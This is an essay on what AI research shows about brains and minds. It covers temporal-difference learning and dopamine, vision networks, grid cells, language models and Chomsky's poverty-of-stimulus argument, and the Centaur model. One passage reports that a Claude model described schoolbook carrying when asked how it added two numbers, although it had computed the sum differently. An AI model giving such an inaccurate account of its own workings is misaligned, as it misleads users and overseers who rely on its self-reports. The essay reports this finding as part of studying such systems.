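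Guest and colleagues accuse many neuroscientists of mixing the two. These neuroscientists say the mind is a kind of computer, which implies that very different mechanisms could do the same thing. But then they judge their models by how closely the insides match measurements of the brain, as if the mind were a kind of porcelain. Guest and colleagues add that nobody designed the brain, whereas real reverse engineers know that someone designed the object they are studying, and can often steal or buy information about the design.

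This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a high correlation as proof that a network works like a brain, but it is less convincing as an argument that the two approaches are incompatible. Multiple realisability implies that many mechanisms could sort a row of cards, but a person sorting cards on a particular day uses one of them, and psychologists can reasonably want to know which. Seeing the row 1, 4, 2, 3 after the first move would be good evidence for the first method. Similarly, someone who wanted to know how the Soviet clone worked, and not just whether it ran IBM's software, would have had to look inside it. Marr's levels exist so that researchers can ask about both function and mechanism.

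Guest and colleagues also cite a theorem that no general procedure can decide, for every possible pair of computers, whether the two will always give the same outputs. Engineers still established that a particular clone ran IBM's software well enough to be useful.

Biologists have explained how organs work even though no one designed them. In 1628 the physician William Harvey showed that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit, partly by working out which way its valves let the blood flow. Guest and colleagues could answer that Harvey was doing ordinary science, with theories and tests, and that cognitive scientists should do the same and stop calling it reverse engineering, but then the disagreement would be mostly about what to call the work.

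### Three ways to build it

What human-level AI could teach depends on how people build it, and especially on why it resembles us where it does.

An emulated brain would resemble a person because researchers had copied the person's brain, part by part. As the microprocessor study suggests, they might not understand it at first. But they could pause it, copy it, change one thing and restart it, if they judged it acceptable to do this to something that might have experiences. For instance, they could leave out the neuromodulators and see whether the copy could still follow a conversation. If it could, theories that say those chemicals are essential to conversation would be wrong. Thousands of such experiments would gradually show which details of the brain matter for which abilities. Of the three routes, this one would probably teach the most about people. Some of the lessons would come early,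 because researchers would have to learn a great deal about neurons to make a working copy.

By contrast, a system trained on human records, such as a large language model, produces human-like text because engineers trained it to, so we should expect the resemblance whether or not it works as people do. The two probabilities in the formula above are then nearly equal, and the match is weak evidence about how people think. Resemblances that nobody trained for are more informative, such as making the same unusual mistakes as people for the same reasons, provided that those mistakes were not in the training data.

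Such a system can still reveal what is in the records. If a network learns an ability from text alone, text contains enough information for at least one kind of learner to acquire it. Before such networks existed, people could reasonably doubt this for many abilities. Children may learn differently, since they hear far fewer words than these networks are trained on.

A system that learned without human records could not have copied us, so its resemblances to people would need another explanation. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, rediscovered many openings that human players had developed over centuries, most likely because they are good openings. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens and a retina for a similar reason, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. From such resemblances we can learn about the problem being solved, which is Marr's computational level,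 but much less about the algorithm used to solve it. AlphaZero, for example, considered tens of thousands of positions a second, which no human player does.

The differences would also be informative. If a machine that had never met people found a much better solution to a problem, one that no person had considered, psychologists could ask whether our usual solution comes from limited memory, limited time or tradition. But a machine that had learned everything for itself might have interests and concepts so unlike ours that we could compare little.

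Real systems may combine the last two routes, as many of today's language models do, which makes it harder to tell where a given resemblance came from.

### Aircraft and birds

Flight is a useful test of how much a machine can explain about an animal that it does not resemble. Aircraft have engines and rigid wings, while birds have muscles and feathers, but the same equation gives the lift on both:

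$$L=\tfrac12\,\rho\,v^2\,S\,C_L,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ is the speed, $S$ is the area of the wings, and $C_L$ is a number that depends on their shape and angle. In level flight or a shallow glide, lift has to roughly equal the weight $W$, so the speed must be about

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2\,(W/S)}{\rho\,C_L}}.$$

A wandering albatross's wings carry about 140 newtons per square metre, and a fully loaded jumbo jet's carry about 7,000. At sea level, with $C_L$ at 0.6, the albatross has to fly at about 70 km/h and the jet at about 490 km/h. The jet's wings carry 50 times as much per square metre, so it has to fly about seven times as fast. In practice, flaps increase $C_L$ so that the jet can take off more slowly.

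Marr also used the example of flight. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, whose shape makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. Yudkowsky uses flight to discourage engineers from imitating people, since aircraft "are not kept aloft by analogies".

The history of flight gives (b) some support, but not much. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a satisfactory theory of lift, which physicists worked out over roughly the next 15 years, so building an aircraft did not by itself explain flight. But the Wrights had tested some 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and once aircraft existed, many more people had the motive and equipment to find out how wings worked. Building aircraft helped produce a theory that also applied to birds.

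Whether the comparison holds for minds depends on whether thinking, like flight, has principles that apply to every system that does it. Yudkowsky's candidates include Bayes' theorem, which specifies how evidence should change a belief, and the search trees that chess programs use. Both apply to people and machines. But human intelligence might be a large collection of tricks that suited our ancestors, with few principles in common. A machine with a different collection would then explain little about ours.

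Even a complete theory of aerodynamics would not explain how a pigeon's nervous system times its wingbeats, why the bird moults, or how it finds its way home. Biologists had to study pigeons to learn about those things.

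## What building machines taught about perception, reward and skill

Engineers have built machines that play chess, learn from rewards, recognise objects and keep track of where they are, and each time someone has drawn conclusions about people or animals. Some of those conclusions have held up much better than others.

### Chess and the one-year-old

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry instead. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, and an IBM engineer had to move its pieces. Hofstadter had already changed his mind by 1996, when he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought. He compared chess programs to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings.

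So superb chess does not require general intelligence. That discovery explains little about how people play, which psychologists learned mostly by studying players. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that grandmasters did not search much further ahead than good amateurs, but were far better at reproducing a position they had seen for a few seconds. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that most of this advantage disappears if the pieces are placed at random. Strong players apparently recognise thousands of patterns, while Deep Blue relied on fast search.

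Seeing and moving turned out to be much harder to build than chess. In the summer of 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system, and the problem then occupied researchers for decades. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand. On this view, seeing feels easy only because so much of the processing is unconscious.

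Much of the perception half of the paradox no longer holds. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that 29 of the 38 teams in the last ImageNet contest, in 2017, labelled more than 95% of the photographs correctly, matching or beating people. Some of the movement half is becoming outdated too. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing. Six finished, the fastest in 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later the winning robot took about 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance.

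In October 2025 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO, a household robot from the company 1X, and it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. The robot was this slow even with a person controlling it remotely, so part of the difficulty must lie in its hands and sense of touch rather than its intelligence.

The paradox therefore still holds for handling objects in cluttered homes, but no longer for running or labelling photographs. Moravec's explanation is also less secure than it once looked, because robots may lag only because nobody has collected the data. The internet contains trillions of words and billions of pictures, but no comparable record of what fingers feel when they pick up a wet glass. There is also a selection problem, since people remember the tasks on which machines and humans differ strikingly and forget the many that are easy for both or hard for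 both.

### Learning from rewards

Research on reward has produced the best example of an idea from AI explaining something about brains, though the idea started with experiments on animals. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one signal predicted an outcome, and then presented a second signal together with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second signal, a result known as blocking. They already expected the outcome from the first signal, so it didn't surprise them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into an equation in which an animal learns in proportion to the gap between what it expected and what it got. The equation treated each trial as a single event and left out the timing within it. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto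 extended the idea to real time in the 1980s.

Their method, temporal-difference learning, gives every moment $t$ a value $V_t$, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on. At each step it computes an error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then changes $V_t$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error. A positive error means that things have turned out better than expected.

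Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a second later a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 10. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be ½. Before the light comes on, the monkey expects roughly nothing, so the error when it does is the light's current value, $V$. The error when the juice arrives is $10 - V$.

| Trial | Value of the light (V) | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
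| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| After many | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The error moves from the juice to the light. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error when it was due is 0 − 10 = −10.

Wolfram Schultz had spent more than a decade recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that most of these neurons, between 55% and 80%, behaved like the error in the equation. They fired more after an unexpected reward or a signal that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Without a theory of this kind, researchers would have had little apparent reason to look for that last pattern.

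The theory also implied that dopamine should cause learning, not just accompany it. In Kamin's experiment, the rat learns nothing about the second signal because the error at the outcome is zero. If dopamine is the error, artificially activating dopamine neurons at that moment should make the rat learn about the second signal. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues did this in 2013, using light to activate neurons that had been made sensitive to it, and the rats learned. Other researchers briefly silenced the neurons, which had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

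### Optimists and pessimists

AI researchers later improved the algorithm, which led to another finding about brains. Standard temporal-difference learning keeps a single average of the possible rewards for each situation, but in 2017 a group at DeepMind got better results on video games with programs that learned the whole range.

One way to do this is to have many units that learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 10 or 0. A unit that learns at rate $\alpha^+$ from positive errors and $\alpha^-$ from negative ones stops changing, on average, when the two balance:

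$$\tfrac12\,\alpha^+(10-V)=\tfrac12\,\alpha^-V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{10\,\alpha^+}{\alpha^++\alpha^-}.$$

A unit with equal learning rates settles at a prediction of 5, the true average. One that learns four times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles at 8, and one that learns four times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles at 2. A reward of 6 is then worse than the optimistic unit predicted and better than the pessimistic unit predicted.

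In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues looked for this in recordings from mice that had received drops of liquid in seven sizes. The same medium-sized drop raised the firing of some dopamine neurons and lowered that of others. The neurons that needed a bigger drop before their firing increased also tended to react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the algorithm requires. Neuroscientists had tended to treat such differences as noise. The team tested the prediction on existing recordings, but nobody had made it before it was derived from the algorithm.

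### What the dopamine theory gets wrong

Many dopamine neurons do not seem to signal reward errors. Dudhabhate and Costa say that the reward-error signal is clearest in the pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the error should be zero in the simplest model. Assuming that value rises more and more steeply close to the goal can resolve this mismatch.

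Other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. Animals can learn that one neutral signal follows another when neither has ever led to a reward. Every $r$ and $V$ in the equation is then zero, so $\delta$ is zero too, but this learning also depends on dopamine. Dopamine may signal errors in predicting much more than reward, such as which event comes next. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) criticize the usual models on other grounds in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*. These models assume that the brain has a fixed series of time steps ready for each stimulus, which becomes unworkable when an animal meets a great many stimuli. They propose that the brain learns its sense of time along with the rewards.

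The latest challenge comes from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They gave thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 a day, while another waited about 600 seconds and had six. On average, the first group took 94 trials to learn that the tone predicted sugar water, and the second took 8.8. The second group's trials were about ten times as far apart, so both groups needed about the same total time, and the first group seems to have learned nothing from nine-tenths of its rewards. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, as did learning about electric shocks.

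In standard temporal-difference learning, the modeller chooses $\alpha$. A defender of the theory could make it grow with the time between rewards, but the theory doesn't predict this. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the animal looks back from each reward and works out what came before it. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it.

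### Networks that see

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared neural networks with neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system used to recognise objects. They showed the networks and the monkeys the same pictures, found the weighted sum of a network's units that best predicted each neuron's firing, and tested that sum on new pictures. Networks that were better at naming objects also predicted the neurons better. A network trained only to name objects did better than one trained directly to predict the neurons' firing.

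Many researchers concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain, and that better AI would automatically bring better models of vision. Cadieu, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2014) were more careful. They wrote in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that it had yet to be determined whether the networks used mechanisms similar to the brain's.

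Bowers and colleagues argue that the mechanisms are in fact very different. They want researchers to change one thing about an image at a time and see whether people and networks react alike, and the networks often fail such tests:

- Researchers gave a network a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat. The network answered "elephant" with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three guesses.
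- If the outline of a camel's silhouette becomes jagged, people still recognise the camel, but networks do much worse. If someone cuts up the silhouette and rearranges the parts, networks cope better than people do.
- People notice when one part of a figure moves from above another part to below it. Networks mostly ignored such changes, even after training on them.
- Networks can memorise about a million images of random static, each with an arbitrary label, which no person could do.

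Bowers and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Marin Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs. The position of each patch indicated the object's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patches instead of the objects. Yet for certain placements of the patches, its internal activity resembled activity in a monkey's IT about as closely as an ordinary network's did. Monkeys don't recognise objects by such patches, so the resemblance cannot have come from recognising objects in the same way.

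Similarly, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with scans of the corresponding brain area in people (*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*). After training and fitting, all nine predicted the area's activity well, so the match does little to show which of them, if any, works as the brain does.

### The replies

The same journal published replies to the criticism. In one, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) accept that no current network explains all the findings from psychology. But they argue that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, and that a failed hypothesis doesn't refute the language. For instance, the discovery that networks rely more on texture than on shape led to training methods that make them rely more on shape. They add that a network, unlike most psychological theories,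 can make a definite prediction about any picture.

In *Let's move forward* (2023), DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues complain that the critics offer no alternative model. They also defend Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match data from brains and behaviour. Michael Spratling, writing in the same debate (*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, 2023), agrees with most of the criticism but thinks a model of vision that cannot process images isn't worth evaluating. He also blames neuroscience and psychology, which he says have mostly catalogued where and when things happen, while modellers need to know how and why.

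Golan and colleagues are right that no experiment could refute neural networks in general, since a large enough network can imitate almost any mechanism. For the same reason, we cannot learn much about the brain from the success of networks in general. Experiments can test only a particular network, with a particular mechanism, as an explanation of how people see.

Later evidence has weakened the hope that better AI would bring better models of vision. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks matched IT more closely as their accuracy rose, until they labelled about 70% of ImageNet correctly. At that level they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks matched less well, and a network from 2023 that beat people at labelling was no closer to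 IT than a small one from 2019. Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and found that the most accurate networks increasingly relied on other parts, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

Researchers can train networks to see more like humans again. Linsley and colleagues trained some to use the parts of images that people had marked, which also improved their match with the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) brought networks closer to human vision by training them on grainy pictures, as reported in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*. These results suggest that much of the mismatch with human vision comes from the training data, though perhaps not all of it. Bowers and colleagues cite networks that had learned to rely on shape but went back to other clues as soon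 as a new task allowed it.

Networks do pass some controlled tests. Certain changes to an image affect people's confidence without a matching effect on their accuracy, and *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports the same pattern in networks. But the paper acknowledges that the similarity may come from the images rather than from a shared mechanism.

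The 2014 result still shows that networks trained to recognize objects, without biological data, learn features that predict much of the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The stronger claim that IT's purpose is object recognition now has less support, partly because networks trained without labels also predict these neurons' activity well.

### Grid cells

A rat that has wandered in the dark can run more or less straight home because it tracks its position from its own speed and direction, an ability called path integration. In 2005, researchers in Norway discovered neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that may help it do this. Each of these neurons, called grid cells, fires at many places in a room, and the places form a regular triangular grid across the floor.

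Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete designed a network by hand to explain this in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008). In models of this kind, each neuron suppresses others around it, and activity on the sheet of neurons settles into evenly spaced bumps. Signals about the rat's speed and direction push the whole pattern across the sheet as the rat moves. A neuron fires whenever a bump passes over it, which happens at regular intervals across the room. They also proposed experiments to test whether the rat's brain works this way.

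In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind tried the opposite approach. They trained a network to do path integration in a simulated room, without telling it how, and about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. An artificial agent that used the network could take shortcuts through mazes. Another group published a similar result the same year. The results seemed to show that any good learner that had to track its position would develop grid cells, which would explain why evolution produced them.

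Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Fiete tested that explanation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly all of them learned path integration, but only a small share developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the modellers represented the correct position in training. Grids appeared when the target was a set of simulated "place cells", each active around one spot and suppressed in a ring around it. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that real place cells do not have this shape. With more natural targets, such as plain coordinates, the networks learned path integration without grids. The spacing of the grid also depended on the width the modellers had chosen for the place cells, so the spacing could hardly count as a prediction.

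Fiete has a stake in this as co-author of the hand-built rival model, but the argument rests on simulations that anyone can repeat. Supporters' findings are also consistent with the argument. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) obtained grid-like units "under a proper setting of training parameters", including in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as a sign that grids are a generally useful code. That may be true, but if grids can appear in networks that don't navigate, and networks can navigate without them, then finding grids in a network that navigates does not show what they are for.

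Later work has identified more carefully which assumption produces which feature. A review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), reports that requiring a network to encode position efficiently can produce triangular grids that point in different directions, and that also requiring path integration aligns them. This is evidence that path integration matters for the shared orientation of real grid cells. But several of these models produce only one group of cells with a single spacing, whereas rats have several groups. The review also says that no one has yet reported a trained network that uses the mechanism in the hand-built models, which relies on cells that respond to both position and direction.

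### Why the dopamine case is stronger

Sutton and Barto's equation was complete before anyone compared it with a dopamine neuron. It gives a number for every moment, including moments when nothing happens. The dip at the missing juice follows from the subtraction in the equation, so modellers could not adjust the equation to produce it. The equation also implied what should happen if someone interfered with the neurons, and Steinberg's results in rats matched that prediction. A brain that learned very differently would have been unlikely to pass all these tests.

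The vision and grid-cell networks matched the brain too, but researchers found the match after training and then had to guess what caused it. In vision, many different networks matched about equally well, including one that relied on the wrong part of the picture. In navigation, the match depended on settings that had little to do with the theory. Both results had some value, but they left open which calculation the neurons are supposed to be doing, which the equation had specified in advance.

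Research on large trained networks can also produce explicit rules. Dabney's prediction came from such research, and it concerned a rule that can be written in one line and has consequences for individual neurons. Burak and Fiete's model of grid cells is similarly explicit. An explicit rule is also more useful than a trained network when it fails. Burke's results in mice contradicted a particular assumption about how much an animal learns from each reward, so researchers know which part of the theory to change. A network that explains half of the variation in IT doesn't show them what to change to explain the other half.

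## What language models show about human language and thought

Because engineers train large language models to predict what people write, a model may copy the products of human thought without the processes behind them. This problem matters least for grammar, because children also learn their language from what other people say.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn help. His best-known example is the English yes–no question. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, you move "is" to the front. A child who heard only short sentences like this could conclude that the rule is to move either the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy", where moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?"

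In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got 30 children aged three to five to put questions of this type to a Jabba the Hutt doll. The children made plenty of mistakes, but never that one. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument generalises from such cases:

1. Children reliably learn rules based on how words group into phrases, not on the order of words alone.
2. The sentences they hear fit both kinds of rule, or decide between them too rarely to help.
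3. A learner with no inborn constraints on grammar would therefore often learn the wrong rule.
4. So children have inborn constraints on grammar.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the second step in 2002 by finding decisive sentences in ordinary texts, though nobody knows how many such sentences a child needs. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi challenged the third step in 2023, arguing that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn grammar by predicting words, with no grammatical rules built in.

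Chomsky's defenders gave several replies. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz pointed out that models are trained on vastly more language than any child hears, while the argument is about learning from little data. Roni Katzir objected that models fail to distinguish likely sentences from grammatical ones, whereas people can tell that a sentence is grammatical even if nobody would ever say it. Chomsky, writing in *The New York Times* with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, objected that models learn too much. If a model would learn English no more easily than a language no child could learn, its success with English does not explain why human languages are the way they are.

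### A child's share of words

By most estimates, a child hears millions of words a year, or something like 100 million by age 13. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times as much, and a child would need about 3.5 million years to hear it. Such a model proves that a learner can acquire English from an enormous amount of text, but that was not in dispute.

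The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, addresses this by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supplied text from sources such as transcribed speech, film subtitles, children's books and Wikipedia. One test pairs sentences like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The organisers reported that the best entries in the first year beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving their models simple text before difficult text, as parents might, but this mostly didn't help.

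So a network can learn a large part of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. This is a problem for the third step of Chomsky's argument, at least in its strongest form. But the winning networks went through their text hundreds of times, which no child does, and the organisers later limited entrants to ten passes. In 2024 the organisers also found that entries trained with more computing power generally did better, so extra training partly made up for the scarce data.

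The results are less favourable on Chomsky's own example. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on under 10 million words of speech from conversations with children. The networks learned the surface patterns well, but the questions they formed fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. In another 2023 study, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that networks trained on artificial question data could switch to the right rule if training continued long after they had stopped making errors on their training examples. Researchers have not yet settled whether ordinary networks can learn this rule from what children hear in a plausible amount of training.

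Even if language models can learn grammar without having any built in, it would not follow that children learn it the same way. The models' success would show only that inborn grammar isn't necessary for every possible learner. The models aren't blank slates either, since their design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Their input also differs from a child's. Text is already divided into words, which children have to pick out of a stream of sound, but children can see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak.

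Another reason the largest models are poor evidence here is that their training data includes linguistics texts. The question about the tall man appears in many papers and textbooks, often with a note on which version is wrong. Small models trained on selected text largely avoid this problem, so they are more useful to linguists than the far more capable commercial models.

### Impossible languages

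In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that models learn any language equally well. They rewrote the BabyLM text in a series of artificial languages that no human community could plausibly speak, and trained a small model, GPT-2, from scratch on each. Some of these languages shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed part or all of the sentence. The subtlest ones put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. Linguists often claim that no human language has rules that count words in this way.

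The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Models trained on ordinary English reached low perplexity sooner than models trained on the impossible languages. Models were also better at learning where to put a verb's marker when it belonged right after the verb. Chomsky and his co-authors had written that models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". This is false for GPT-2 as a claim about how easily models learn.

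Some of the differences, though, say little about the learner. A ten-word sentence has 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. If someone picks one at random, even a perfect learner's perplexity can rise by a factor of up to

$$(10!)^{1/10}\approx 4.5,$$

because the order is unpredictable. The fixed shuffles are a fairer test, since anyone who knew the scheme could undo it. GPT-2 found those harder than English too, but easier than the random shuffle.

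In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiments, stressing that models learned several of the impossible languages easily and had the most trouble with random order. Tim Hunter made a more specific objection in 2025. In the comparison that matters most for linguists, the English-like rule put the marker right after the verb, and the impossible rule put it four words later. Both rules depend on word position, so the experiment compared a short distance with a long one. Chomsky's argument is about the difference between rules that count words and rules based on phrases, which the experiment did not test.

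Later studies used more languages. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested 12 and found that GPT-2 could mostly tell a real language from its impossible versions, but that some impossible languages were easier for it than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider range of languages and alterations, and reported that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 has a mild bias toward languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property, so some of their structure may come from how sequence predictors learn in general, which would not require an inborn grammar. But the bias seems too weak to account for every language that linguists call impossible.

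It is also uncertain which languages are impossible for people to learn. No one has raised a child on such a language, so linguists infer what is impossible from existing languages and experiments with adults, and they disagree about the answer. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes a more modest use of the models. Researchers could change a network's design until it had trouble learning the same languages that people do, then treat the changes as hypotheses about what children bring to learning language.

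### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, their attempt at a general model of human behaviour, in *Nature* in 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments on topics such as memory, gambling and learning, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote out every session as text. They then added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained the added weights to predict each participant's next choice.

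Researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data had not been used to train it. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when a task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, when a gambling game had three options instead of two, and when the task was logical reasoning, which its training experiments had not included.

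These predictions are impressive, but a psychologist can't learn why anyone chose anything by looking at Centaur's 70 billion weights. Centaur can also behave in ways no person could. Bowers and other critics found that it could repeat back 256 digits, when most people manage about seven, and that it would produce reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to always pick a certain letter. A participant who understood the order would have followed it, but Centaur still did fairly well at predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may have relied more on patterns in earlier choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves, than on what the task was.

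Binz's team trained Centaur on human choices, so its failures are more informative than its successes. They show that a system can predict people's choices well in 160 experiments without sharing a trait as basic as their limited memory.

Centaur can still help psychologists find explanations, as Binz and colleagues showed. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. The team had another language model suggest a strategy that people might be following, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the strategy did not. They revised the strategy to cover those choices until it predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. The result was a short rule that psychologists can read and test. Comparing the strategy with Centaur showed how much predictable behaviour the strategy had left unexplained.

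### Where people and models part ways

Claire Stevenson, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested children aged seven to nine, adults and four language models on letter puzzles such as "If 'ab' changes to 'ac', what should 'gh' change to?" They then gave all of them the same kind of puzzle in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet of symbols. According to the University of Amsterdam, the children got 67% right with the symbols, while the models struggled, with some scores below 20%. Stevenson attributes this to even young children understanding an alphabet as an ordered sequence, while the models mainly recognise patterns in familiar situations.

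The failure may have a narrower cause. After Mitchell and Martha Lewis found similar weaknesses in earlier models, Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it was allowed to write and run a program that counted positions in the alphabet. They argued that GPT-4 could reason by analogy but was bad at counting. Newer models may also do much better, given GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But even if they now solve every puzzle, the study shows that the older models' success with the ordinary alphabet was misleading, because they got the same answers as the children by a method that didn't carry over to a new alphabet.

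Tom McCoy and colleagues found a more direct sign that models depend on their training text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. A person working letter by letter might guess a few words from context, but could still decode an unlikely message.

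Models also copy human explanations. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. Some of its internal features estimated the size of the answer, others computed the last digit, 5, and the model combined the two results. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method people learn in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A psychologist who trusted that description would be wrong about how the model added. Van Rooij and colleagues warn more generally that mistaking such systems for minds distorts and impoverishes our picture of ourselves.

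Yet people give false accounts of their own thinking too. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for preferring it. Self-reports are therefore unreliable evidence about thinking in both people and models, but researchers can also examine a model's internal computations.

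### A workspace inside a language model

Most of what a brain does is unconscious. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that as you read, circuits in your brain adjust your posture and control your breathing without your noticing. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace". On this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for limited room in the workspace. Whatever gets in is broadcast to all the other processes, so you can talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for an unfamiliar task.

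In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began by looking for ideas that a model was ready to put into words. At each layer, the model's internal state at a given point in the text is a long list of numbers, $h_\ell$. The team calculated how a small change in this state would affect the state of the final layer, at the same point or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

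$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual method of choosing its next word gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say at some point. The averaging filters out words that matter only in one particular context. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens and uses the name J-space for the part of the model's activity that the lens picks out.

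The words on the list often appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

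In one experiment, researchers used a Spanish passage that never named its language. They swapped the model's component for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
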